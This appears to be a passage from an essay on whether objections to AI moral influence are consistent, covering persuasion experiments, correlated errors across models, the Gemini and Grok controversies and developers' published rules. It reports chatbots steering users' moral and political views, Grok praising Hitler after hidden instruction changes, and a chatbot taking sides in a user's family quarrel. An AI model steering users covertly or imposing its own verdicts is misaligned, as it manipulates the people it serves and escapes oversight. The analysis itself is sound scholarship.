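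In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed what people believed about a chatbot's politics without changing its instructions. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, one group read nothing about bias. A second read that AI models have biases in no particular direction and that companies try to correct them. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party opposing their own. A fourth read a stronger version of this warning, with a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman and a politician from that party.

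Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 16 to 40). The lighter warning reduced persuasion by 23 percent. About 34 percent of unwarned participants reversed their view completely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strong warning. The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

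Both warnings that ChatGPT favoured the other party reduced persuasion significantly more than the general statement about bias. This suggests that people object more to bias against their own side than to bias in general. But only the general statement added that companies try to correct the problem, which could also explain the difference. The study also had no group who read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. If such a group had been just as wary, that would have been good evidence that people object to bias on principle.

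Participants who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more, and showed no clear sign of just dismissing the chatbot. They were arguing against the economists' consensus, and the warning had told them only whose side the chatbot was on, so the result may be less reassuring than it seems to someone who worries, as Sharma and colleagues do, that users accept a chatbot's verdicts without thinking. The strong warning also lowered support, by 0.24 standard deviations, for politicians using AI to gather information about policy. As in the nudge experiments, learning that a tool belonged to the other side made people think worse of the tool in general.

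Partisan cues do not always have this effect. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) rechecked an experiment in which persuasive messages worked just as well on partisans who knew their party's leader disagreed, and the finding held. The two results are compatible because a person can accept a good argument that her party leader rejects and still distrust an argument from a source she thinks is working against her.

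### Considering the opposite

Older research suggests that a question like the symmetry check can reduce bias as well as expose it. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted some participants to consider the opposite, for example by asking how they would have judged a study if its result had been the opposite. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

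This fits the nudge experiments, where telling people to put an example aside did not stop it from affecting their ratings. That instruction is much like telling them to be fair, which is so vague that a biased person can conclude she already is. A specific question gives her something to check.

The method also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. The number influenced experts less when they listed reasons why it might be wrong.

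Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest showing people uses of a nudge from across the political spectrum, side by side. In their first experiment, every participant saw both liberal and conservative examples, but on separate pages and attached to different nudges, and the bias still appeared. Someone using the symmetry check on a critic should therefore put the two cases next to each other and ask her to explain any difference in how she judges them. These studies didn't ask participants whether moral influence was acceptable, so it is only a reasonable guess that the check would reduce bias about AI.

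### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have reversed the direction of AI moral influence and asked people whether the influence was acceptable. Researchers have reversed the direction to test whether people's views change. An experiment on acceptability could run as follows.

1. Ask participants for their views on ten moral questions, such as whether adult children must look after their parents, and how sure they are of each.
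2. A week later, have each participant read about an adviser who talks to people with no settled view on one of these questions and brings 20 in every 100 of them round to one side.
3. Let chance decide whether the adviser is a chatbot or a human, whether it pushes toward or away from the participant's own view, and whether it openly gives reasons or hides its purpose. For comparison, have two more groups read about a chatbot or a human with no stated direction.
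4. Ask how acceptable this adviser is, and then how acceptable its method is in general, leaving the example aside.
5. Some weeks later, show each participant the mirror image of the case they saw, and ask the same questions.

The questions should include views that appeal to the left and to the right, so that the results don't depend on one side's attitude to technology. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) offers a model. It found that chatbots persuade people less after disclosing that they intend to persuade them. It used 60 British policy positions, four from each of 15 areas, with at least one that leaned Labour and one that leaned Conservative. Some participants also saw the chatbot's actual instructions before the conversation. In the missing experiment, participants in the open condition could read two sets of instructions that differed only in the view they named.

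Giving participants descriptions of the conversations is safer than showing them real ones. People tend to find arguments for their own side better, so participants who read transcripts could fairly say that one chatbot had reasoned well and the other badly. Fixing the number of people who change their minds also stops participants from imagining that the chatbot arguing against their side is more powerful.

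In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans judge uses of AI from a list of 100. How acceptable each use was could be predicted very accurately from whether people thought it risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability. The missing experiment could usefully ask about these qualities too. People might reasonably see more risk in a chatbot that argues against what they believe, but a method is equally honest whichever view it serves. If participants called the same open method dishonest more often when it opposed their views, their dislike of its direction would be affecting how they saw the method.

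Suppose that using a chatbot instead of a human lowers acceptability by 0.6 points when the adviser disagrees with the participant. If the drop is also 0.6 points when the adviser agrees, the group's objection to machines doesn't depend on direction. If the drop is only 0.1 points when the adviser agrees, most of the apparent objection to machines was to machines that disagree with the participant. The groups with no stated direction would help show whether people are too harsh on their opponents or too lenient on their allies. Researchers could also calculate the same figures separately for people who welcome AI moral influence.

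A participant like Carl would say he rates the opposing chatbot lower because it spreads a falsehood. That is a fair reason to rate that chatbot lower, but a weaker reason to rate the method lower in general. If the direction of influence changed participants' ratings of the method even after they had tried to set the example aside, the truth of their moral views would not explain the difference.

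The experiment would have to be fairly large. Researchers need about 350 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. They need about 1,400 to detect whether the penalty for AI differs by that much between the two directions, because they are comparing two differences, each of which is uncertain.

### Why an average cannot convict one critic

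Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show that a particular critic was biased. In their first experiment, Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated how far each participant favoured nudges with conservative examples over nudges with liberal ones. The correlation between this preference and the participant's politics was 0.24. With a correlation of that size, the more conservative of two randomly chosen participants would lean further toward the conservative examples about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

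A critic's own record is usually better evidence than her membership of a group. Suppose an experiment found that 60 percent of critics would drop their objection if AI pushed their own view. If we know only that a woman is a critic, we should think it 60 percent likely that she would too. Suppose we then learn that she once publicly criticised a chatbot that agreed with her. If 80 percent of critics who would keep their objection have done this, and only 10 percent of those who would drop it, the probability falls to about 16 percent. Zuckerman, who seemed to pass the symmetry check, has roughly this kind of record.

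Asking the critic directly about both directions is better still, but one pair of answers is not enough, because people's ratings vary randomly from day to day. If a rating on a seven-point scale typically varies by about one point, a critic who doesn't care about direction will still give answers two or more points apart about 16 percent of the time. If she answers a pair on each of eight different moral questions, her average difference will vary by only about half a point. An average gap of two points would be very unlikely by chance, and it would be fair to ask her to explain it.

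## Do objections to concentrated or hidden influence survive the tests?

A critic whose answers hardly change when AI pushes her own view may still object that too few companies give moral advice, or that these companies influence people without telling them. Bruno makes the first objection. In the grid of eight cases, he objected to a single developer whichever side it took, so he does well on the symmetry check. The reversal test still applies to him, because the concentration of moral advice can fall as well as rise.

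### Would fewer shared sources be better still?

One measure of concentration is the chance that two randomly chosen people get their moral advice from the same source, which equals the sum of the squares of each source's share. In an invented example, before chatbots, a national church gives 20 percent of a country's moral advice, a broadcaster gives 10 percent, and relatives and friends give the rest, each with a tiny share. The chance is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Later, one chatbot gives 40 percent, and a second chatbot, the church and the broadcaster give 10 percent each, so the chance rises to 0.4² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.19.

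Bruno thinks this rise is bad. If he would have welcomed a fall from 0.05 to 0.02, for instance because the church had lost half its share and nobody had replaced it, he passes the reversal test, much as Sandel did by wanting parents to shape their children less. If he thinks 0.02 would have been worse too, he has to explain why the level just before chatbots was best. He could say that a society needs some shared moral advice to hold together, but that wouldn't explain why 0.05 is the right amount.

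The concentration of influence was also changing before chatbots. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes how mass media once narrowed what people heard, how search engines, recommendation systems and posts by ordinary users then spread that power more widely, and how a few language models may now be concentrating it again. So "before AI" could mean 1965 or 2015, and someone who would prefer to go back to three television channels is not objecting to concentration.

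Chatbots could reduce concentration. In a country where one church gives 60 percent of the moral advice and many small sources give the rest, the measure is 0.36. If three companies' chatbots take 20 percent each and the church keeps 20 percent, the measure falls to 0.16. A critic of concentration should welcome the chatbots in that country, unless all three give the same advice.

Many critics would rather exempt existing institutions. Maginnis, for example, wants families and churches to keep the influence he fears they are losing to AI. He has other objections to AI, but if he also objected to concentration, he would need a reason to object to a chatbot that gives 40 percent of the advice and not to a church that gives 60 percent.

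### When advisers make the same mistake

One reason to object to concentrated influence is that everyone who relies on the same chatbot may make the same mistake. Suppose five advisers each serve a fifth of the population, and each has a 0.2 probability of being wrong about a given moral question. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in 3,000 questions. If everyone instead relies on one equally reliable adviser, the probability that everyone gets bad advice is 0.2, which is 625 times as high.

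The table adds two cases in which all five advisers sometimes copy the same source, which is also wrong a fifth of the time.

| Advisers | Nobody misled | Everybody misled | Average share misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, independent | 33% | 0.03% | 20% |
| Five, copying on one question in ten | 37% | 2% | 20% |
| Five, copying on half of questions | 56% | 10% | 20% |
| One shared adviser | 80% | 20% | 20% |

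The average share of people misled is the same in every row, and a single adviser makes it more likely that nobody is misled. A critic who cares only about the number of people who get bad advice therefore has no reason to prefer five advisers. She has to add that a mistake everyone shares is worse than the same amount of error spread around. This is plausible, because people who got good advice can argue with those who didn't, whereas a shared mistake may go unnoticed. But the protection from having five advisers weakens quickly as they become less independent. If they copy a common source on just one question in ten, the chance that everybody is misled is about 63 times as high as with full independence.

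Computer scientists call the situation in the last row an algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising the worry that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors. Raghavan has since written a qualified defence of monoculture with Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which points out that people's errors are unlikely to be independent either. Hiring managers at different firms tend to overrate attractive candidates, for example. Priests from the same seminary and teachers with the same textbook probably share moral mistakes in the same way, and whole societies once accepted slavery. The first row therefore describes no real group of advisers, and the useful question is whether chatbots' errors are more correlated than people's.

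*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. Human annotators and language models judged 500 short moral cases, such as whether an act was wrong or an excuse was reasonable. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which newer models have since replaced. On average, pairs of these three models gave the same verdict in 91.2 percent of cases, compared with 88.1 percent for pairs of people.

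Agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two advisers who are both right also agree, so a gap this small does not show that shared errors are rare. Each of the three models matched the majority of the human annotators on 88 or 89 percent of cases. If the models had departed from the majority independently, two of them would have agreed only about 80 percent of the time. The actual figure implies that when one model departed from the majority, a second also did so about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent under independence. These departures need not be errors, because the majority may have been wrong, and Machidon and colleagues do not treat its view as the moral truth.

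The models also gave more similar reasons than people did. When annotators judged an act wrong, they chose from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and gratitude. The overlap between two annotators was the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. It averaged 0.69 between models and 0.42 between people. So a woman who asks a second company's chatbot about her quarrel with her mother will probably hear more of the same reasons than if she asked a second person. The real difference may be larger, because the human annotators came from a pool of only five people, who may have been more alike than the people she could ask.

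This supports Zuckerman's fear that models agree regardless of who owns them. It also means that counting three companies as three sources understates how concentrated advice has become. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that different companies' models differed systematically in how much weight they gave to various moral concerns.

### Privacy, scale and accountability

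A critic might single out chatbots because their advice is private, so others can't answer it as a rival preacher can publicly answer a bad broadcast sermon. But an aunt's advice to her niece is also private. The critic has to object to privacy combined with central control, since no company decides what thousands of aunts will say. The company might satisfy that objection by publishing a large anonymous sample of the moral advice its chatbot gives.

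She may also complain that chatbots adapt their advice to each user. This complaint is in tension with the worry about shared mistakes, because a chatbot that tells everyone what they want to hear doesn't mislead them all in the same way. *Narrowing the Horizon* warns both that models promote a narrow set of perspectives and that personalisation can create even narrower echo chambers. Both can happen, but making chatbots more uniform would reduce the echo chambers while narrowing the overall range of perspectives further, so a critic who raises both objections has to decide which problem she would rather live with.

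Scale is another possible reason, since small effects could add up across many users, as Teng and colleagues warned. Yet the Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, so the number of people reached doesn't set chatbots apart. A better version of the argument is that the people at the top control a chatbot's advice more directly. A company can change overnight what its chatbot tells everyone, while a pope who changes a teaching depends on some 400,000 priests to explain it, and a few will do so reluctantly or not at all. An education minister depends on teachers in the same way.

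This is a principled reason to exempt churches and schools, but not social media platforms, whose owners can also change what everyone sees by adjusting how they rank posts. A critic who relies on it should want the platforms to lose influence too.

An objection based on weak accountability groups sources of moral influence differently. Voters can replace a school board, and in Britain a regulator can fine a broadcaster for breaking impartiality rules. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's morals can usually do little except switch to another. But many churchgoers can't vote out their bishop either and can only leave. Someone whose only complaint is weak accountability should also accept an equally dominant chatbot run by a public body that voters control. Someone who fears shared mistakes should still object, because the voters and the chatbot could be wrong in the same way.

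### The case for a shared adviser

Concentration can make bad advice easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan, who write mainly about hiring, argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm ranks every candidate. When many algorithms interact, it is hard to tell which one caused a result. The same may be true of moral advice. Researchers could put the daughter's question to one chatbot 10,000 times, changing only her age or her religion, but they couldn't test 10,000 human advisers this way. Sharma and colleagues could find the cluster of family quarrels because one company held all the conversations. Once a company finds a fault, it can also correct the fault for everyone.

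OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about the public rules for the company's models, adds that written rules help outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or what the company intended. Such rules, which most families don't have, also force the company to make policy changes explicit.

But usually only the company can see the conversations, and if it can correct everyone's advice, it can also corrupt it. An enthusiast who favors concentration because it makes correction easy should imagine her opponents making the corrections. If she would then prefer many independent advisers, ease of correction is not her only reason for favoring concentration.

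Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture is that people stop trying alternatives. In their model, people choose one after another between two options of unknown quality, and each picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option happens to do badly early on, everyone abandons it, and nobody gathers the evidence that would show it is better. When several groups keep separate records, one of them may persist with it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, given enough time, a population divided in this way is less likely to misidentify the better option.

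In hiring, this problem is smaller because firms can't all employ the same person. Most of them have to take someone further down the list, and they learn how good that person is. Hedden and Raghavan note that film awards are different, since every jury can honour the same actor. Moral views are like the awards, because everyone in a country could adopt the same view of duties to parents at once, and then nobody would find out how families do under a different one. A shared moral adviser therefore lacks the safeguard that a shared hiring algorithm has.

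Other protections may carry over. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which a little variety was enough, for example when some people had unusual preferences or ignored the recommendation. Some people do resist chatbots, as in Wise and colleagues' experiment on defence spending.

A single adviser could also combine the knowledge of many. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, one algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best candidates. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. Estimates of a candidate's ability can be averaged, but "you owe her a visit" and "you owe her nothing" have no useful average. A chatbot could explain the disagreement instead. Firms also learn fairly soon whether an employee is good, while a society may need generations to learn whether a moral norm was a mistake.

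### Gemini, Grok and "woke AI"

Companies and governments have steered models in opposite directions, so we can apply a rough symmetry check to real people. In February 2024, users discovered that Google's Gemini would draw Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Within days, it stopped Gemini from producing pictures of people. Elon Musk called Google's programming racist and "anti-civilizational", and many conservatives also criticized the company.

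In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's own company, xAI, began bringing up "white genocide". xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change and started to publish the chatbot's standing instructions. In June, Musk complained that Grok was repeating the mainstream media and said he was working on it. In July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologised after the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, condemned the posts.

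Musk evidently doesn't object to owners adjusting a chatbot's outlook. He would probably say that Google had moved its model away from the truth and that he was moving his toward it. This answer, which Carl also gives about duties to parents, turns a complaint about manipulation into a dispute over what is true.

Other people were more consistent. The investor Paul Graham mocked Gemini's images in 2024 as a self-portrait of Google's corporate culture. When Grok started talking about South Africa, he said it would be really bad if the people who controlled widely used AI systems editorialised them on the fly. That objection applies whichever side those people take.

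Governments have done the same kind of thing. The 2024 Republican platform attacked President Biden's executive order on AI for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The only dogma the order named was diversity, equity and inclusion, though its supporters can say that requiring neutrality is the opposite of imposing an ideology. The order's examples included historical images like Gemini's, which Google had withdrawn almost a year and a half earlier, but not Grok's praise of Hitler only two weeks before the order.

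How the government applied the order is better evidence than its wording. In August 2025, a coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen urged the White House budget office to keep Grok out of government, partly because Grok failed the order's own standard of neutrality. In September, the government's purchasing agency announced a deal offering Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each. The budget office's guidance on the order, issued that December, relied largely on documents that vendors supply about their models. If the administration defended the deal by saying that xAI had fixed the fault, the same defense would apply to Google, which had also fixed its own.

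The same test applies to opponents of the order. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the campaign against "woke AI" a civil liberties nightmare. A group that objects to this use of government purchasing power should also object if a later president refuses to buy models that question diversity programmes. The coalition's letter was not necessarily inconsistent, since people can dislike a rule and still ask the government to apply it evenly.

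These cases are not exactly parallel. Drawing a Black soldier in Nazi uniform is mainly a factual error, while praising Hitler is a moral error and does more harm, so a person could reasonably be angrier about Grok. Silence is also weak evidence, because few people comment on every scandal. The clearest evidence comes from people who condemned one side's steering and also made decisions about the other side's, as Musk and the administration did.

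### Would disclosure be enough?

Someone who objects to hidden influence should object when a chatbot secretly promotes her own view. She should also object much less to a chatbot that promotes a view she opposes once its makers disclose its instructions. If she still objects just as strongly, her complaint was mostly about something other than secrecy.

The Grok case is a partial test of whether disclosure answers the objection to hidden influence. The instruction about politically incorrect claims was public before Grok praised Hitler, but that did not satisfy people who read the posts, because they objected, with good reason, to the content. However, xAI later traced the posts to a different set of old instructions, which had come back into use for about 16 hours. The published instructions therefore had not shown users everything that was steering the chatbot, and a critic of hidden influence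 could fairly say that full disclosure had not yet been tried.

The order on "woke AI" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing the model's instructions or other documentation. As written, then, the order could allow an agency to buy a model with an open political slant. A critic who cares only about secrecy could accept this part of the order even if she disliked the president who signed it.

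A critic who objects to hidden influence can easily answer the reversal test. She would presumably want more disclosure from advertisers and broadcasters too, so she isn't defending the current level. Children's books are a harder case for her, because a story about a generous rabbit teaches children to share without disclosing that purpose. If she exempts the story, she might explain that parents can read the whole book before their children do, but can't read every conversation a child might have with a chatbot.

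Disclosure also can't reveal an intention that nobody had. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* compared models with a sample of American adults, using a theory that sorts moral concerns into types. Liberals tend to stress concerns such as care and fairness, and conservatives put more weight than liberals do on loyalty, authority and purity. Most of the models gave more weight than the sample did to the concerns liberals stress and less to the conservative ones, and larger, more capable models differed more from the sample. The study used few questions, so its results are preliminary. If the lean came from training texts, there may be no secret instruction to publish, but the company could still measure the lean and tell users about it.

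Disclosure also would not satisfy a critic who objects to chatbots giving moral verdicts. She should ask whether she would also want newspaper advice columnists and priests to give fewer of them. If she would, her objection passes the test. If she exempts columnists, she could justify the difference by pointing out that hardly anyone consults a columnist several times a day, as they might a chatbot.

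### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's rules for its models, stated the goal "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It prohibited a model from steering users to pursue an agenda of its own, including by hiding facts or leaving out viewpoints. The model was generally supposed to give context without taking a side on moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, but it was supposed to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

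One example in these rules is close to the daughter's case. A user asks whether to break up with a man she may no longer like. The approved answer first tells her that only she can decide, and the rules count "Honestly? Yes" as a violation. By this standard, Claude should not have told the daughter that she owed her mother nothing.

In another example, a user is considering cutting off all their friends. The approved answer warns that this might leave the user lonelier and suggests talking to the friends first. The answer favors keeping relationships because it follows a rule that the model should support users' ties to other people. A critic of hidden influence can accept this, since anyone can read the rule, but a critic who wants chatbots to have no effect on people's values can't. Carl might wish the rule went further.

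In its 2026 essay, OpenAI says that if it trained models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is close to Bruno's objection, though OpenAI is a company he might want to restrain. The essay also describes a promise never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions the company gives a model. The promise would rule out secretly rewriting those instructions to favour either political side.

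The promise covers instructions in OpenAI's own products, but not training or the many services that other companies build on its models. Under the 2025 rules, those companies could tell a model to take a particular viewpoint and to keep their instructions confidential. A campaign's chatbot might therefore argue for one side while its users had no way to see the instruction. OpenAI did say that it would not allow anyone to use its models for large-scale manipulation, but manipulation is hard to distinguish from one-sided argument.

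OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), the new rules keep objectivity as a strong default. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one just because it guesses the user would like it. The rules would forbid a chatbot from siding with the daughter merely because she seems to want support.

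Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the company's most basic commitments, including the one on manipulation, are unchanged. He quotes a new warning that a model undermines people's agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual choice as a choice she has already made. This rule applies equally to a chatbot that favours duties to parents and to one that opposes them. However, the model still chooses which regrets to mention. Asking the daughter whether she would regret losing her mother pushes her in the opposite direction from asking whether she would regret ten more years of quarrels.

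Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a family quarrel in which only one side talks to the chatbot.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a different approach and relies more on character than on rules. It says Claude should be reticent about its own opinions on divisive political questions. It also includes a test for hidden influence, which is that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The test is the same whichever view Claude is promoting, but it could miss a verdict that Claude would be comfortable giving in public, such as the one it gave about the mother. The constitution also notes that copies of the same model make highly correlated choices, so their shared mistakes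 add up.

These documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its rules. Outsiders can test some of this by asking a chatbot the daughter's question, then the mother's, and comparing the answers. A promise about hidden instructions is much harder to check, because outsiders would need to know every instruction the company had given the model that day.
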